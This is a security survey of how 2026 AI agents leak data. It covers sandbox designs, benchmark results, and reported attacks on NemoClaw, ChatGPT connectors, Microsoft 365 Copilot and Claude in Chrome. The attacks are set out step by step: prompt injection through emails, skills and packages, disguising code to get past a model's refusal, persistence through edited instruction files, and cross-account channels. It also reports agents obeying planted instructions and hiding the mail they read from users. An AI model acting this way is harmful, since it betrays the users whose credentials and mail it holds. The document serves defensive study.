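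Removing the container's network access stops a command from uploading the data directly, but the message tool runs on the host and can still email the records to the attacker. OpenClaw can also leak the data through an image address in its Telegram reply, as OpenHands did through its chat window. Since the attacker needs only one working method, the second step remains highly likely and the score stays at 9.

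| How the data leaves | Where it happens | Container with no network | With both added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command uploads it | Container | Blocked | Blocked |
| The message tool emails it | Host | Still works | Only to approved recipients |
| An image address in a reply carries it | User's Telegram app | Still works | Address removed or rewritten |
| Risk score | | 9 | 3 |

The two added controls are a list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in OpenClaw's replies. Together they make the second step unlikely, so the score falls to 1 × 3 = 3. The first step stays highly likely because the assistant's job includes reading email from customers.

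The scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale, so the drop from 9 to 3 does not mean that two-thirds of attacks would fail. The analysis also assumes that the container can still query the database, which a container with no network could do only through a special arrangement. The recipient list may also be hard to apply in this case, because the attacker is a customer and a support assistant has to be able to reply to customers. A rule that each reply may contain only the recipient's own records would be safer, but the mail tool would need a way to identify whose records they are.

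### NemoClaw and OpenShell

NVIDIA released an early preview of NemoClaw on 16 March 2026. It puts the whole assistant, including the main program and the message tool, inside a sandbox. Software called OpenShell runs the sandbox and controls its network traffic from outside. This closes the gap in OpenClaw's own arrangement, since a message the assistant sends now has to pass the same checks as an upload by a command. But it moves the assistant's settings, memory and instructions into the sandbox, beside any hostile code that runs there.

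| | OpenClaw's own container | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Main program and message tool | Host | Sandbox |
| Commands and file tools | Container | Sandbox |
| Standing instructions and memory | Host, unless the user shares the folder | Sandbox |
| WhatsApp login | Host | Sandbox |
| Network access for commands | None by default | Listed destinations, for named programs |

OpenShell's rules are more specific than an ordinary allowlist. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network access* (2026) explains that each entry lists destinations and the programs that may contact them, and that OpenShell allows a connection only if both match the same entry. For example, a rule can let the version-control program git reach GitHub without giving a general download tool in the same sandbox the same access.

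OpenShell identifies a program by checking the kernel's record of which file is running, and ignores the name the program was started with. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, it also records a fingerprint of the file and refuses the connection if someone later replaces the file. Malware therefore cannot get access by naming itself git, but it can run the real git and control what it sends. Rules for Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, allow even more, because Node will run any script it receives.

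For some sites, OpenShell also decrypts the traffic and checks each request, so it can allow downloads and block uploads. But for compatibility reasons, it checks only the destination and the program when traffic goes to the npm package registry, so it cannot tell a download from an upload there.

When the assistant tries to reach an unlisted site, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the user whether to allow it. An approval lasts until the user destroys the sandbox, so a site approved in haste can stay open for months.

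NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes several levels of access. The default, Balanced, includes package registries and web search but no messaging services. Another level, Personal, lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address through the two standard web ports without asking the user. NVIDIA warns that an agent at this level can send data to any service it can reach, and recommends the level only for trusted work. Its name may still attract people setting up a personal assistant, and choosing it removes the limits on which programs can contact which destinations for web traffic.

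NemoClaw's current version keeps most model keys outside the sandbox. The assistant sends a placeholder, and OpenShell replaces it with the real key when the request goes to an approved destination. OpenShell also blocks the cloud metadata service from which Sonrai took credentials in AWS's sandbox. But NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* notes that some chat connections, including WhatsApp, still keep their login credentials inside the sandbox. Code running there might be able to copy them.

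### Lasso's tests

In April, *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) demonstrated two ways to steal data from an early version of NemoClaw. Pearl works for Lasso, which sells security products for AI. Each attack began when the user asked OpenClaw for help building a tool to track cryptocurrency prices.

In one, OpenClaw started from a malicious GitHub project that the user had named, although it might also have found the project by searching. OpenClaw followed the project's instructions to install its software packages, and the installation ran a script that Pearl had written. The script copied OpenClaw's settings file, which contained its credentials and API keys, into a pull request on Pearl's own GitHub project. It used git and gh, GitHub's command-line program, which OpenShell's rules allowed to contact GitHub.

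Pearl wanted the attack to work even if the victim had not connected a GitHub account, so she included a token for her own account in the script. Rehberger had similarly hidden a key to his own Anthropic account in a document. At first, GitHub detected and revoked the token, and OpenClaw refused to run the script. After Pearl disguised the token, the script ran. OpenClaw soon identified it as malicious, but the credentials had already been exfiltrated.

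The other attack used a malicious npm package. Its installation script copied itself to another folder and registered a recurring OpenClaw job, so it would keep running even if someone deleted the package. The job tested which programs could reach which sites and detected that Node could reach the chat service Discord. It then sent the last 30 lines of the sandbox's command history to Pearl's Discord server, and could have sent keys or settings the same way.

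The script also added an instruction to SOUL.md. Pearl suggests that an attacker could use this to make OpenClaw favour the attacker's packages in later projects or mislead its owner about security. OpenClaw gave no warning during this attack. The sandbox also contained OpenShell's log of network traffic, which an attacker could read to find further ways out.

Pearl had to change four things by hand before the tests would work:

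- She added OpenAI's address to the permitted destinations, because OpenClaw could not otherwise reach its language model.
- She added Node to the rule for Discord, which listed no programs and so did not work.
- She added Node to the rule for npm, which gave the wrong location for the program.
- She installed gh, which the rules permitted but the sandbox did not include.

According to Pearl, NVIDIA had fixed three of these problems in later versions and had an open ticket for the fourth. She argues that any real user would have made the same changes to get a working assistant. That seems fair for the connections to OpenAI and npm. The first attack depended on gh, which many developers would install anyway. In the second attack, though, the data left through Discord, which did not work in the version she tested until she edited the rule, so that test applies mainly to people who use Discord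 with their assistant.

### NVIDIA's reply

Lasso reported both attacks to NVIDIA before publishing them. NVIDIA ruled them out of scope for its vulnerability programme. It said that NemoClaw uses OpenShell "specifically for scenarios like the one described" and that the sandbox exists to limit the impact of prompt injection. Lasso replied that the sandbox had not limited the impact, since the attacks had sent credentials out of it and changed the assistant's instructions.

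NVIDIA was right that nobody had broken the sandbox, and Pearl agrees that OpenShell enforced its rules correctly. The sandbox also protected the rest of the computer, whereas on an unprotected Mac the same script could have looked for the browser profiles and keychain that ClawHavoc's malware took. But the keys inside the sandbox still gave access to accounts outside it, so the owner of those accounts was harmed. The two companies were largely discussing different boundaries, as NVIDIA's answer fits what Prasakis calls the host boundary, while Lasso had tested the internet boundary.

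NVIDIA had encouraged people to expect protection at both. In March it published a page titled *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026), which gives OpenShell as the answer. NVIDIA's current documentation is more careful and warns that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path".

The default rules have also changed. Pearl found GitHub among the permitted destinations, and NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), last updated on 28 April, still listed it. But at about the same time, by version 0.0.18, NVIDIA had removed GitHub from the documented baseline, and users who need it now have to add it. It is unclear whether Lasso's report prompted the change. The new default would block the first attack on an assistant that never uses GitHub,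 but a developer who adds GitHub and gh for daily work makes the attack possible again.

Lasso, which sells a similar defence, concludes that fixed rules are not enough and that a defence has to understand what the agent is trying to do. Its own tests give some reason to doubt this approach. OpenClaw assessed the scripts in this way, but its check came too late in one attack and failed completely in the other. A dedicated monitor might do better, but Pearl got past OpenClaw's check just by disguising the token. Keeping the keys out of the sandbox is more dependable because it would make the settings file much less useful to a thief, though it would not have protected the command history or SOUL.md.

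Pearl told Underhill (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, that employees were increasingly setting up personal agents at work, often without their employer's knowledge. The person choosing the network rules may then be an employee who simply wants the assistant to work, and the company's security staff may not know there are rules to check.

### Changes that outlast the attack

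An altered instruction file is harder to deal with than a stolen key, which the owner can revoke once they discover the theft. A line added to SOUL.md looks like any other instruction in the file and continues to affect the assistant until somebody notices it. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in coding agents, which read their instruction files as standing guidance and cannot tell which lines the user wrote and which came from a skill. They conclude that removing a malicious skill does not undo the damage.

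Such a line can also restart the theft. It might be an instruction to reinstall the attacker's package, or to include certain information in future messages. Keys the owner creates after the first theft would then also be at risk.

Rebuilding the container removed everything an attacker had planted in the code interpreters of 2023, but it may not do so for a personal assistant. An assistant is useful partly because it remembers its owner's preferences, so its files have to survive a rebuild. NemoClaw copies the assistant's complete home folder and workspace into the new sandbox, and would probably copy a SOUL.md that an attacker had altered.

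OpenClaw's own container partly protects against this, because by default the tools inside it cannot see the assistant's real workspace, where SOUL.md is kept. A user can also give those tools read-only access to the workspace, but OpenClaw then disables its tools for writing and editing files, which is a serious loss for anyone who uses it to write code or keep notes.

To clean up after an attack like Pearl's second one, the owner has to delete the package, the copied script and the recurring job, replace every key the sandbox held, and compare the assistant's instructions and memory with a copy made before the attack. Few people keep such a copy. Without one, the owner has to read files that the assistant may have been rewriting for months and decide which lines do not belong.

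## 2026: measurements of how often agents give data away

If assistants reliably refused malicious instructions, owners would avoid that clean-up, and it would matter less that the container holds passwords and keys. In 2026 several research groups measured how often agents refuse such instructions and how often they carry them out.

### What a refusal can prevent

A refusal helps when an attack needs the model to do something, such as run a program or put a password in a message. Niu, Qu and colleagues tested this with a backup-management skill in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026). The skill's instructions said that a security audit, which was invented, had authorised the agent to display passwords in full. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the trick and refused, but GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash followed the instructions.

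The model cannot refuse an attack if the hostile code runs without it. An OpenClaw skill can include a plugin, which loads directly into OpenClaw's main program. In 20 tests, a malicious plugin searched for credentials as soon as the program started and copied them to a file for the attacker, before the model had received any text. This worked every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with all five models tested. It never worked on SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, because SeClaw does not load any plugins that come with skills, including useful ones. The test counted copying the credentials to the file as a success, so a network block might still have kept them from leaving.

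Scripts are a mixed case because the model usually has to start them and could decline. In another 20 tests, the user asked the agent to run a script supplied with a skill, such as an image generator, that also collected credentials. The attack succeeded on NemoClaw 16 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 times with GPT-5.4, even though Opus resisted most other attacks much better. Niu and colleagues suggest that Opus was more likely to run the script because it follows users' instructions more closely.

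### 146 tasks on data crossing a boundary

SafeClawArena is a benchmark, a standard set of 406 test tasks. Of these, 146 test whether credentials cross a boundary, for example from a project's settings into an email, a shared document or a log. Niu and colleagues ran each task in a new container. They placed fake passwords and keys in the project's files, had a simulated user make a plausible request, and searched nine kinds of output for the fake values. A simulated version of Google's office services recorded what the agent would have sent.

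The table gives the share of the 146 tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 66.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 64.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 4.8% | 17.1% |

NemoClaw's results barely differ from OpenClaw's, which is unsurprising because a sandbox does not control what the agent writes in an email the user has requested. The two GPT models leaked data much less often on SeClaw, but the other three models leaked it more often. Niu and colleagues trace some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worse results to SeClaw's notification tool, which has a required field for the message text. The model put real values in that field that it had left out when writing freely on OpenClaw.

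The success rate is a poor guide to how much an agent leaked. Each task also has a security score, which falls as planted secrets leak, with a database password weighted more heavily than a chat token. Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw had a success rate of only 8.2%, but its average security score was 0.67 out of 1, meaning that about a third of the secrets by weight leaked. On SeClaw, the success rate doubled, but the leaked share fell to 6%.

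Some tasks count a password as leaked even if it appears only in the user's own chat or in a log on the same machine, so the 67.8% for GPT-5.4 overstates how often an attacker would have received anything. A password in a log is still available to any hostile code that later runs on the machine.

### How a password ends up in the wrong document

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a program cannot connect to its database. The agent has to read the settings file, which puts the database password in its context. Later in the same conversation, the developer asks for a guide for new staff that includes the database's address. Projects often store the address, username and password on one line. The agent copies that line into the guide, and everyone who can open the guide can log in to the database.

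Twelve of the 146 tasks follow this pattern. Another 15 produce a similar leak from a single request. The user asks the agent to read the project's settings, summarise them in a Google document and email the link to the operations team. The agent needs the settings to write the summary, but it can copy the passwords into both the document and the email.

These cases involve no malicious instruction for the model to refuse. To prevent the leak, it would have to keep a value it needed for one task out of the next task, where it doesn't belong. An allowlist would help no more than it does with accidental leaks to GitHub.

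Starting a new conversation for each task removes the password from the context. SeClaw similarly keeps separate contexts for different messaging channels. On the two groups of tasks where this should help, the average success rate of attacks on SeClaw was 14 percentage points lower than that of attacks on OpenClaw.

But starting a new conversation does not delete copies the agent has saved. In 20 other tasks, the user asks the agent to debug a problem and save the main findings to its memory. The agent may save the password with them and repeat it weeks later in answer to an innocent question. All three platforms also write known kinds of credentials in full to a log file, although they hide them on the screen, and the agent may repeat them from the log when someone asks for help with a fault.

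### Harmless requests on a desktop

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a Linux desktop from screenshots. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 handwritten tasks in which the user's request is always harmless. The danger comes either from something the agent finds on the screen, such as a phishing page, or from the result of doing what the user asked. In one example, the agent forwards a document to someone outside the company even though it contains confidential credentials.

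Ding and colleagues described in advance which actions would count as harm. Visiting a phishing site counted only if the agent also entered personal information. For 250 tasks, a GPT-4o model compared the agent's actions with the description, and its verdicts closely matched those of human experts. The other 50 tasks used misleading pop-ups, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked the option to trust them. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if any run caused harm.

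By that measure, attacks succeeded in 48.0% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and 73.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack success rates for six openly available models each averaged above 90%. On the 25 tasks about data exfiltration, the rate was 44% for Opus and 92% for Sonnet.

When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. This is a serious weakness for protecting data, because an agent may open several windows before it sees a password in a document.

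Refusals were rarer still in systems that use one model to plan a task and another to carry out the steps. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but had carried out in such a system. Attacks succeeded in 27.9% of these tasks when Sonnet was given the user's original request, and in 79.1% when it was given the planner's full list of steps. A step such as typing a username looks harmless by itself, and Sonnet could not reliably work out the user's purpose from the list.

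Added safeguards helped unevenly. The researchers selected 50 tasks on which Opus had caused harm in all three runs, then added an instruction to look for and refuse harmful actions. The rate of harm fell to 50% for Opus, but only from 98% to 84% for Sonnet. MirrorGuard, a monitoring system, reduced the rate on the same tasks from 100% to 24% for one open model. But in another test it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, so few people would want to use it for daily work.

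### SkillSafetyBench

OS-Blind places the danger on the screen, whereas *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) places it in the skills an agent uses and the files that come with them. The researchers adapted 47 ordinary tasks into 155 attack cases. In each case, the user makes a legitimate request, but the researchers have altered something the agent relies on, such as the skill's instructions, a helper script or the agent's stored memory. A program written for each case then checks the files and records left by the agent for evidence of one particular unsafe action.

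Jin and colleagues tested nine combinations of four command-line agents and seven models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 (15.5% of cases) and most often against Codex with GLM-5.1 (50.3%). The rate for GLM-5.1 was 33.5% in Claude Code, so the software around a model can make a large difference. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed more of the original tasks than any other combination, but attacks against it succeeded in 41.8% of cases.

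These percentages cover more than data theft, because the 155 cases also include sabotage, false conclusions and hidden changes that persist after the task. Only five cases are classed as leaks through the agent's output, and another five involve requests for credentials or other sensitive information. The study is more useful as a measure of how readily agents trust a skill's files. The ClawHavoc campaign exploited the same readiness to trust in people.

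The researchers also tried two defences on 60 of the cases. A written security policy made attacks on Codex less successful, but Codex then completed fewer tasks. A set of automatic checks on Claude Code's tools blocked several risky actions without lowering the overall success rate.

### Developers' own injection tests

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, results varied with the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against the model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without the safeguards.

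Claude Opus 4.6 ran the malicious scripts in SafeClawArena, where the user asked it to run them, so its zero in that coding test does not mean it was safe for programming in general.

Later cards report further progress. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found it similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared as agents. Anthropic uses adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the model, as well as outside testers and a programme that rewards people for finding successful attacks.

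OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. Most attackers would have to use tools or outside content, since they cannot type into someone else's chat.

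SafeClawArena is an outside comparison that includes Google's models. On its 100 prompt injection tasks, attacks succeeded in 49% to 71% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% to 73% against Gemini 3 Flash, and 17% to 23% against Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the platform. The researchers wrote the malicious documents in advance, so the attacks could not adapt to a refusal, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

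To work out the risk to an assistant, an operator needs to know how many attempts the testers made, whether they could adapt their attacks, and which safeguards were running, not just that the model resists injection better than the previous one.

### A small risk repeated many times

Suppose each malicious message that an assistant reads has a 1% chance of making it leak data. The assistant then resists any one message with a probability of 0.99. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of another, it resists all 100 with a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

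1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 63%. Reducing the risk per message to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% after 1,000 such messages. Only messages that contain an attack count here. Many people's assistants may receive very few, while one that answers a company's public support address could receive hundreds.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same message 100 times and the model always responds in the same way, a 1% chance of a leak stays at 1%. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 fall between full independence and exact repetition. The chance of at least one success was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, whereas independent attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

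OS-Blind shows the same pattern, with Claude Opus 4.5 failing repeatedly on some tasks and handling others safely every time. Over three runs of 300 tasks, it caused harm at least once in 144 tasks (48%) and all three times in 89. The average run therefore caused harm in between 36% and 42% of tasks. If that risk had been the same for every task and independent between runs, roughly three-quarters of the tasks would have had at least one harmful run.

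This makes the risk to one person lower than the simple calculation suggests, but it also means that a message that works against one assistant will probably work against others with the same model and settings. An attacker can test messages privately on their own copy, then send the one that works to thousands of people. An attacker who learns from each refusal can also raise the chance of success over time, in which case 63% could be too low.

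### Planted secrets, artificial tasks and older models

The fake passwords in SafeClawArena contain the word "CANARY", security researchers' term for a planted marker. Niu and colleagues argue that an agent cannot tell them from real credentials by their form, but a capable model might well recognise the word. It could then be careless with a password it knew to be fake, which would make the measured rates too high, or unusually careful because it suspected a test, which would make them too low. The search for exact values would also miss secrets that the agent had rewritten in another form, so some undercounting is likely. None of this affects the finding that passwords from a settings file can end up in an email during ordinary work.

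Researchers designed the situations in all three benchmarks to go wrong, so a rate of 67.8% does not mean that an agent leaks credentials in two-thirds of its daily work. Nobody can use it to estimate how many people have lost data, either. The rates are better suited to comparing models or testing a defence. They may still be relevant to an office where staff often ask agents to summarise settings or forward documents, since many of the tasks imitate those requests.

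The tested models are also out of date. SafeClawArena used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, SkillSafetyBench tested models up to GPT-5.5, and OS-Blind tested Claude models from 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November, and Anthropic and OpenAI report better resistance to prompt injection since the tested models were released. Current models would probably do better on the prompt injection tasks. Improvement is harder to predict where the user's own request leads to the leak, as it did with the malicious scripts, and a better model would make no difference to the malicious plugins.

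## Summer 2026: mail read through connected accounts without a stolen password

When an agent reads mail through a connector, the agent's provider keeps that access on its own servers, so a malicious plugin that searches the container for credentials will not find the user's mail password. Between late July and September 2026, three security companies published attacks that could still reach a victim's mail without the password, by steering the agent. Two began in containers with no internet connection, and the third took place in the user's own browser.

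### How a connector works

When a user sets up a connector to let ChatGPT search their Gmail, ChatGPT sends them to a Google page where they log in and see which permissions it is requesting, such as reading messages. If they agree, Google issues a token to OpenAI, which keeps it on its servers. OpenAI never receives the password, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password.

When the user later asks what time their flight leaves, the model writes a request to search the mailbox for the airline's name. OpenAI's software attaches the token and sends the search to Gmail. Gmail returns the matching messages, and the software adds their text to the model's context.

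The container is not involved in this exchange, so an attacker with full control of it would find no Gmail token to copy and could not open the mailbox from another computer. This is safer than keeping a key in an environment variable. The attacker can read mail only while the agent is following their instructions, and only until the user disconnects the account.

But the model that calls the connector also runs code in the container and reads whatever the code prints. Hostile code can print an instruction to search the mailbox and pass the results back to the container. If the model complies, the provider's software attaches the token as usual, since the request comes from the user's own session. In this attack, another case of the confused deputy problem, the container receives the text of the mail without ever holding the token.

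In September 2025 the security company Radware used prompt injection alone to obtain mail through ChatGPT's deep research feature, in an attack called ShadowLeak. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's deep research mode let attackers steal Gmail data*, the user received an ordinary-looking email with instructions in hidden text. When the user asked for research that involved their inbox, the agent copied personal details from another message and sent them to the attacker's server. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so nothing on the user's computer could have detected the transfer.

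Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that OpenAI responded to attacks of this type by strengthening its checks on links that carry stolen data in their addresses. Radware then found new flaws that let the theft continue. The agent could still read the mail, so an attacker only needed another way to send it out.

### The package server shared by ChatGPT's containers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT's container from leaking data through DNS, a flaw Check Point Research had reported. On 8 September, Check Point published a report of another leak, found by its researcher Alexey Bukhteyev.

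ChatGPT's containers had no direct internet access and could not contact containers belonging to other accounts. However, OpenAI let them download software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. Containers from different accounts used the same server.

Artifactory can store short notes, called properties, alongside each package. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) reports that the credentials in each container let it both read and write these notes. A container in one account could therefore leave text that a container in another account could read moments later, which Check Point compared to a shared clipboard. Longer texts had to be split across several notes.

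The demonstration combined this channel with prompt injection:

1. From a container in their own ChatGPT account, the attacker left a task on the package server.
2. The victim, who had connected Gmail, sent an ordinary message in a conversation that contained the attacker's instructions.
3. Following those instructions, ChatGPT ran code that fetched the task from the package server.
4. ChatGPT read the requested mail through the Gmail connector.
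5. ChatGPT put the mail on the package server, where the attacker's container collected it.

ChatGPT also answered the victim's question without mentioning the mail. The attacker did not need their own server, and the containers contacted only a machine they routinely used to install software. A firewall that checked only destinations could not have distinguished this traffic from a normal software installation.

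For the attack to work, the attacker first had to get instructions into the victim's conversation. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation or use a custom GPT with the instructions in its configuration. The victim then had to send a message, and the model had to follow the planted instructions. The attacker could obtain only what that session could read, which meant the conversation and any uploaded files, and could include Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub if the victim had connected them.

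The victim's only sign of the attack was a label reading "Talked to Gmail" beside the answer. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) notes that ChatGPT recorded it only after reading the mail. A user who had asked about something else might have found the label odd, but the attacker could already have had the messages by then. OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts, would probably have exposed the hidden request, but it also prompts the user for every legitimate one.

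TechRadar's headline, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, is more alarming than the evidence supports, since the article describes only the researchers' own demonstration. OpenAI confirmed it had taken the package server out of service, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point published its report. Check Point warns that other platforms may have the same design.

The server may also have played a part in the more serious break-in at Hugging Face. According to medianet, Check Point said that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in, and that both cases originated in this shared service. It is unclear which case prompted OpenAI to retire the server.

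The error was letting containers write to a service they needed only for downloads. Read-only credentials, or a separate copy of the notes for each account, would have closed the channel while still letting users install libraries. Neither change would stop planted text from making ChatGPT read the mailbox.

### ChatMate and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work that can access a user's mail, files, calendar and chats. Like ChatGPT, it runs Python code in a container to analyse spreadsheets and documents. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data-security company Rubrik, broke out of that container.

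Lahav bypassed the safety check that made Copilot refuse suspicious code, then used a badly protected file to gain root, the administrator account with full control of a Linux system. Root access gained him almost nothing, because the container had no internet access or working name lookups and he could not reach other Copilot sessions, including those on his own account. The container held only what Copilot had sent it for the current task. Hostile code there could have asked Copilot to fetch mail, but could not have sent that mail out of the container.

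Lahav got out of the container through a service on the host that the container could contact. The service did not check who had sent a request, and faults in how it handled names let him write files on the host, which he used to run his own code there as root. He found no other customers' containers on the machine. But the host needed an internet connection to do its job, and Microsoft had applied the network block only to the container.

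Lahav could now send documents from the container to an outside server. This disappointed him because he could get only what the user uploaded during that session. About a week later he realised the connection could also carry instructions in the other direction. The attacker could type a prompt, which went through the host into the container and reached Copilot as the output of a program. Copilot followed the prompt with the victim's permissions and returned its answer by the same route.

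Rubrik named the attack ChatMate and calls the technique remote prompt execution. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, it lets the attacker see each answer before choosing the next question. For example, the attacker could ask which contracts the victim was negotiating and then request the most valuable one. The exchange could continue until Copilot reached its turn limit.

To start the attack, the victim only had to upload a Word document with hidden instructions and ask Copilot to deal with it. The attack did not need the victim's Microsoft password or token, and Rubrik does not describe stealing either. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Rubrik recorded the demonstration, so Rubrik simulated the internet connection to the attacker. It says everything else was real.

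Attackers can sometimes steal data from Copilot without escaping the container. Rubrik mentions Reprompt, an attack by the security company Varonis that used Copilot's intended internet functions. ChatMate required far more work because Microsoft had properly disconnected the code's container, except for its access to the service on the host.

### Microsoft's fix and the severity score

Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. According to Rubrik's timeline, Microsoft fixed the route to root inside the container on 19 March and the escape in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 reward. Rubrik's Joe Hladik said in an interview reported by Villamil (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, that Microsoft had patched the flaw by mid-March, but that date fits only the first fix.

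Microsoft's official notice, *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), followed on 9 June. It scores the escape at 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. That is "High" on CVSS, but Microsoft's own system rates the flaw "Critical", the top category. Microsoft knew of no attacks using it and considered them unlikely.

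The notice describes a flaw in Azure Kubernetes Service, a Microsoft product for running containers, and does not mention Copilot, so a company that uses only Copilot could easily have missed the connection. The flaw extended beyond AI assistants because the faulty service also ran on Azure Kubernetes Service machines, and customers who run those machines have to install an update. The score measures the danger of an attacker taking over the host. The mail and files the attacker could then reach depended on the victim's permissions, which vary greatly between a trainee and a finance director.

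### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Many websites treat access to a mailbox as proof of identity. A user who has forgotten a password can request a reset link by email. Some services email a one-time code when someone logs in from a new device, and others have no passwords and email a login link each time. Anyone who can read these emails can use the links and codes in them.

An attacker who can read a victim's mail through an agent can request a password reset for the victim's account on another website, then have the agent find the reset email. This requires only permission to read mail, so a connector that cannot send or delete messages still carries the risk.

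The attacker must act quickly because codes and links often expire within minutes. This was an obstacle in the ChatGPT attack, which advanced only when the victim sent a message. With ChatMate, the attacker could have asked for the latest login code at any point during the session. Accounts that also require a passkey or a code from an authenticator app are safer, provided the website does not let users replace that second factor by email.

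### Zenity's takeovers through Claude in Chrome

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, carried out such takeovers with Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. The extension worked in the browser where the user was already logged in, and the browser attached the session cookies to each request. The takeovers involved no container or mail connector.

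Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how researchers sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim asked Claude to summarise their recent mail, Claude read the instructions and used a tool that runs JavaScript code in the open web page. Claude refused code that looked dangerous, so the researchers put theirs in an external package that appeared harmless. The code copied the contents of recent emails to the researchers' server, and Claude then gave the victim the summary.

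In another test, the code gave the attacker's Google account permission to edit every file in the victim's Google Drive. Changing the password or ending all sessions would not remove that permission, because Google would treat the attacker as someone the victim had chosen to share the files with. The victim would have to find the unfamiliar account in the files' sharing settings and remove it.

The researchers then used the mailbox to get into three other accounts. For Slack, they had a second copy of Claude, running on their side, enter the victim's email address on the login page. Slack emailed a confirmation code. The software running in the victim's browser read the email and passed on the code, and the researchers logged in. For X, they requested a password reset and used the emailed code to complete it. For Claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, they took the emailed login link from the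 mailbox.

An attacker who takes over a Claude.ai account, as in the takeover described above, can read the user's past conversations and uploaded files and use any connectors the user has set up, such as Google Drive or Calendar. An attack on one browser session could let the attacker use tokens that Anthropic keeps on its own servers, again without seeing them.

Claude in Chrome's ask-before-acting mode did not prevent the attacks. The JavaScript tool could run without separate approval for the website. To reach Google Drive, the hidden instructions made Claude add Drive to the plan it showed the user. A user might well approve a plan to read their email and help with Drive.

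Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity showed related attacks on five AI browsers and extensions at the Black Hat security conference in August. The attack on Perplexity's browser, Comet, began with a calendar invitation. Comet opened the victim's password manager, a 1Password extension that was already unlocked, and the attacker obtained every password stored in it. Those passwords give access to many accounts without any further use of the mailbox.

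### Fixes, refusals and "intended functionality"

Zenity first reported the Claude in Chrome problem to Anthropic on 27 December 2025. A month later the report was closed as "Informative", a label for reports that need no immediate fix. Zenity sent Anthropic a second report, describing the account takeovers, on 12 January. HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed it the next day as a duplicate, and on 27 January Anthropic told Zenity that the report was ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that the problems Zenity found in Claude in Chrome and in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, remained unpatched. OpenAI shut Atlas down that month.

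Zenity also informed Google, Microsoft and Perplexity. CTech reports that some of the five companies issued fixes, while others argued that the behaviour was intended. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to files on the user's computer, but Zenity got around the block twice.

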